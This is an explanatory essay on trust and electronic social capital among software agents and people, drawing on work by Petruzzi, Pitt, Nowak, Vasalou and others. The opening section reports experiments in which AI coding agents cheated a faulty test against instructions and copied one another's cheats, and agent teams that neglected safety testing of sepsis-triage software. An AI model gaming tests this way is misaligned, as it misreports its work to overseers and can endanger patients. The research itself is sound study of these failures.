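Many of today's agents run on large language models and don't follow a fixed formula for deciding whom to trust. Two studies from November 2026 are relevant to whether social capital might work among such agents, though neither tests Petruzzi's model.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. Agents could read their teammates' earlier work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

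This is a problem for any system that relies on agents watching one another. When one of Petruzzi's social players sees another agent cheat, it lowers its opinion of the cheat but doesn't change its own behaviour, whereas observers in Vaid's experiments did change theirs. To some extent they were copying success, as agents did in the household simulations, but a faulty test had made the wrong behaviour successful.

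But agents also copied cheats that had failed. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Public punishment may therefore do less good than Petruzzi's model assumes, perhaps because the record also shows other agents how to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

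However, the results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents working towards the same goal. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to trade off catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. With the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when a single agent did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system or to fix problems they found outside their own part.

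Group chats, mutual review and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code, and also have the manager publish written safety requirements. Either measure alone gave uneven results. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may behave differently.

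Named roles and published rules are closer to Ostrom's institutions than to reputation or personal ties. That fits this kind of failure, because nobody was free riding, and a programmer that did its own part well but ignored everything else would have kept an excellent reputation.

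## What does this work say about people's trust in autonomous systems?

Pitt's group uses much the same account of trust for people as for programs. In this account, which comes from Andrew Jones, to trust is to believe that there is a rule and expect others to follow it. For example, a household that lets a smart meter trade its electricity slots has to trust the meter as well as the neighbours. The rule might be that the washing machine must finish by 7 a.m., and the household expects the meter not to trade away the slot the machine needs.

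The expectation of punishment, which Petruzzi also includes, applies better to farmers sharing a river than to people using machines. Fining a meter would have no useful effect, so a household would have to rely on sanctions against the manufacturer or the electricity company.

Many researchers in multi-agent systems treat trust as a number, typically the probability that relying on someone will turn out well. Jones's account keeps the rule separate from the outcome. A meter may follow its rule and still leave the household with wet clothes because the rule was a poor one. The household then needs a better rule, not a new meter. Petruzzi matches the belief in a rule to his institutions store, and the expectation to the agent's final yes or no. The first match is loose because the number in the store reflects how well an institution has worked, and an agent could be certain that a rule exists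 while rating the institution poorly.

In their Technology and Society essay, Pitt and Nowak define trust more broadly, as a willingness to expose oneself to risk. A household with a new smart meter can at first have only risk trust in it. After a year without trouble, this becomes reliance trust, and the household stops checking what the meter does. That is safe only if the meter stays the same. A software update could change its behaviour overnight, and the household would still trust it because of a record that no longer applied.

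### Repairing trust

Anyone who takes such risks will sometimes regret it. Computer systems usually respond by lowering the offender's reputation. Pitt and Nowak object that this may influence later decisions but doesn't repair the interaction that went wrong. People can repair it through forgiveness, and knowing that they can repair a mistake may make them more willing to trust next time.

Vasalou and Pitt (2005), in *Reinventing Forgiveness*, proposed software to help students on a distance-learning course forgive one another. They objected that ratings give an offender no way to apologise, and that punishing an accident often causes anger and may drive a member away. In their model the victim starts out hostile, and four motivations can change the victim's mind:

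- **The offence:** how serious it was, whether the offender meant it, how often the offender has done wrong before, and how badly.
- **Repair:** an apology, and a good deed that makes up for the harm.
- **The relationship:** what the victim has gained from it, and what it has cost.
- **Empathy:** whether the offender is visibly embarrassed, whether the two have dealt with each other before, how easily the victim feels embarrassment, and whether the victim has done something similar.

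There are twelve signals in all. The judgment of the offence matters most. The program turns it into a percentage for forgiveness and compares the other three motivations with that percentage, so an apology may be enough after a minor offence but not after a serious one. In 2005 Vasalou and Pitt had not yet set the percentages. Treating intent, severity and frequency as yes-or-no questions gave them eight kinds of offence, and they planned to survey the students on how forgivable each kind was.

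A later version used fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a late assignment counts as 70% serious and 30% minor, and the rules give 20% forgiveness for serious offences and 90% for minor ones. The combined forgiveness is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%. Forgiveness therefore rises gradually as offences get milder, instead of jumping at the boundary between categories.

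The person still decides. In an invented case in the 2005 paper, Nick hands in poor work, and Lidia reports this to the program that represents her. It shows her that she has gained from working with him, that this is his first offence and that she did something similar a few months ago. She gives him another chance. Vasalou and Pitt recognised that offenders might learn to exploit such a system. They also worried that a program setting out the details of a serious offence could make the victim harsher.

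In her doctoral thesis, *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas* (2008), which Pitt supervised, Vasalou ran experiments on anonymous strangers who deal with each other only once, as buyers and sellers often do on eBay. She found that systems designed to encourage forgiveness, such as one that gives victims reasons to forgive, can restore a victim's trust in the offender. In another experiment, offenders reversed their behaviour when a mechanism made them more self-conscious. *In praise of forgiveness*, by Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, compares three systems for repairing trust in people who have done harm by accident or only occasionally.

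These experiments dealt with one person's trust in another, with software in between, so they are weak evidence that people would forgive a machine. Some of the signals that encourage people to forgive each other don't apply to machines. A meter can't feel embarrassed, and it can display an apology without any sacrifice. Its past record, the harm it did and whether someone put things right would still matter.

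Petruzzi suggests that an agent could treat forgiveness as another decision based on its social capital records. The records cover past dealings reasonably well but contain nothing about intent or apologies. Forgiveness would also help in his two-player games, where an agent that refuses to play with an offender gets no new evidence from their own dealings. A partner that misbehaved because of a temporary fault could therefore remain shut out long after someone had fixed it.

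### Meters that people did not choose

Pitt and Nowak are mostly concerned with a loss of trust across society, which they blame on three trends. One is management by metrics. Universities, for example, appoint and promote academics partly by citation counts, although Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its meaning once it becomes a target. Constant measurement also implies that professionals can't be trusted to do their jobs.

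Pitt and Nowak also complain that companies have turned relationships into commodities. Social networking sites count friends, and loyalty schemes often reward customers for shopping around while giving worse terms to those who stay. Their last complaint is that governments "nudge" people by presenting choices in ways that steer their behaviour. On obesity, they would prefer governments to regulate the fast food industry and give people enough information to decide for themselves.

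Pitt and Nowak match these trends to Ostrom and Ahn's three forms of social capital, arguing that metrics undermine trustworthiness, counting friends weakens networks, and nudging is based on the assumption that people cannot create their own institutions. Their examples are mainly British, and they give no measurements of trust over time, so they assume the decline more than they demonstrate it.

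Pitt and Nowak compare smart meters with smartphones. People choose to buy smartphones, own them and use them in ways the makers never planned. They can't opt out of a smart meter, don't own it and can't adapt it, and it sends data about them to the electricity company. Pitt and Nowak think this is why some households resisted smart meters, though they describe the evidence of resistance as anecdotal.

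But phones also do far more for their owners than meters do, and most people accept them even though they collect plenty of data. Usefulness may therefore explain this acceptance as much as choice or ownership does. A utility could test this by giving some households a meter they own and control, and others a meter with the same features that the company controls.

As part of their remedy, Pitt and Nowak propose redefining social capital as an attribute of groups of people and devices instead of individuals. On this view, reliable neighbours aren't enough if the platform they all use is untrustworthy. Designers should therefore build moral and social judgments into the platform, an approach called design contractualism.

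One example is Meet the Meter, a game that gives players tasks to do with household appliances. If all the players switch their appliances on at once, the supply cuts out, so they have to arrange turns through a social network. The designers wanted each player to see how a small action had helped prevent a power cut.

Petruzzi's thesis came two years later but kept the individual definition, which leaves out the trustworthiness of the platform. Petruzzi's agents rate one another and their institutions but not the "global entity" that combines their reports, so they would have no defence if it altered the scores.

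### Can social capital turn into money?

Pitt and Nowak dislike metrics, but electronic social capital is itself a set of scores. Each agent has a reason to raise its own score, so Goodhart's law applies. Vasalou and Pitt's work on forgiveness has the same problem, since they criticised ratings and then proposed percentages.

Petruzzi answers that the numbers represent qualitative values and can encourage collective action "without commodifying the resources or actions in the system". He suggests that communities solve some problems better than markets because their members know about one another's relationships, whereas a market may hold information only about transactions.

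These numbers differ from money, although calling a number qualitative doesn't change how anyone responds to it. If A rates B at 0.8, B can't pass the rating on to C and doesn't use it up by dealing with A. The earlier favours system was closer to money because returning a favour used up the credit, but a household could use that credit only with the neighbour it had helped.

A better defence may be that members choose the rules by which others judge them. Pitt and Nowak describe a system for open-plan offices in which workers agree on standards of behaviour, report breaches anonymously and earn social capital for good conduct. Academics seldom have that much say in their citation targets. Helping to make the rules may reduce resentment, but members still have a reason to chase the score.

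Petruzzi admits that someone with a lot of social capital might also take money to act on another's behalf. For instance, a household expelled from a pool could pay a respected member to draw electricity for it. He thinks this would not last, because the others would see that member acting against the common interest and lower its rating.

Under his update rule with w = 0.1, a tie of 0.95 would fall below 0.5 after seven such acts, assuming the others notice them. A careful seller could also stay above the threshold by mixing in enough honest acts. Weighting this offence more heavily would help only if the institution could detect it.

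### Trusting a language model

In *What's It Like to Trust an LLM* (2025), Powers, Urquhart and six colleagues, including Pitt, apply the distinction between risk trust and reliance trust to large language models. They present an argument but no experiment, and they don't use electronic social capital.

Powers and colleagues begin by rejecting the claim that language models are no different from pocket calculators. People already rely on calculators, so the comparison encourages them to skip the caution they would apply to a new technology. A calculator gives the same answer every time, has no bias from training data, doesn't imitate conversation and works only on calculations. Pupils also usually learn some arithmetic before they get a calculator, so they can check the result, whereas anyone can ask a language model about a subject they know nothing about.

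For a more careful decision, they use Lewis and Marsh's general model of trust, which has four criteria. The situation and a person's attitude to risk also matter.

| Criterion | What the user needs to know | Concern about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can it do the task? | Users need skills to judge the answer, and using the model may not teach them those skills |
| Predictability | Will it behave consistently? | Output varies and may contain invented facts |
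| Honesty and integrity | Is it truthful, and did its makers act properly? | Fluent text looks credible even when false, and companies have trained models on authors' work without paying them |
| Willingness and benevolence | Does it act in the user's interest? | The company may want data, revenue or influence |

The points about unreliable output may be out of date, because models have improved a great deal since the journal accepted the article by Powers and colleagues in June 2025. How often current models invent facts and how much skill it takes to get good answers from them need to be checked for each task. Variable output is also a weaker objection than it seems, because a model can word an answer differently each time and still be right.

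Making a model more accurate doesn't determine whose interests it serves. In this respect, a chatbot falls between a smartphone and a smart meter, because people choose to use it but a company controls it and can decide what it tells them. Powers and colleagues give the example of how the Chinese company DeepSeek's model handles the subject of Tiananmen Square.

People may also trust a model because they trust the company behind it, and trust the company because the model seems good, so the two beliefs can support each other without independent evidence. Lewis and Marsh call it proxy trust when an object stands in for other trust relationships. Powers and colleagues compare this with cryptocurrencies, whose users move their trust from a bank to the owners and programmers of a blockchain. They argue that AI companies are similarly taking over trust that people had placed in non-profit sources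 of knowledge. Search engines add to the problem when they put a generated summary where people expect facts.

The rest of the argument is about trust between people. A well-written reference letter is informative partly because it takes effort, which makes it what biologists call a costly signal. If a letter takes two hours, referees will write mostly for people they rate highly, but if it takes 30 seconds, they can write one for anybody. Better models make this problem worse, because readers find it harder to tell a generated letter from one that took two hours.

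Reputation based on other people's reports is also at risk. People often use such reports, including online reviews, to decide whom to trust. Powers and colleagues mention people who blackmailed restaurant owners by threatening to post fake bad reviews. Language models make such reviews easy to write in convincing detail.

They propose changing the signals. Referees could attach evidence for their claims or talk to the employer by phone, and universities could use oral or closed-book exams. Review sites could give more weight to reviews with evidence, such as proof that the reviewer stayed at the hotel. The exams should work however good the models become, as long as students can't use one in the room. Proof of a stay would hinder a blackmailer who had never visited, but it wouldn't stop a real guest from lying.

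Electronic social capital could have a similar weakness, although Powers and colleagues don't discuss it. One of Petruzzi's reputation scores averages reports from other agents. Each report comes from an agent that took part in the game, but in an open system, one owner could bring in many agents, have them play with one another and report that every game went well. Giving more weight to agents with good records would not solve this, because the fake agents could build good records among themselves. Limiting how many agents each household may register would work better, but somebody would have to check who owns them.
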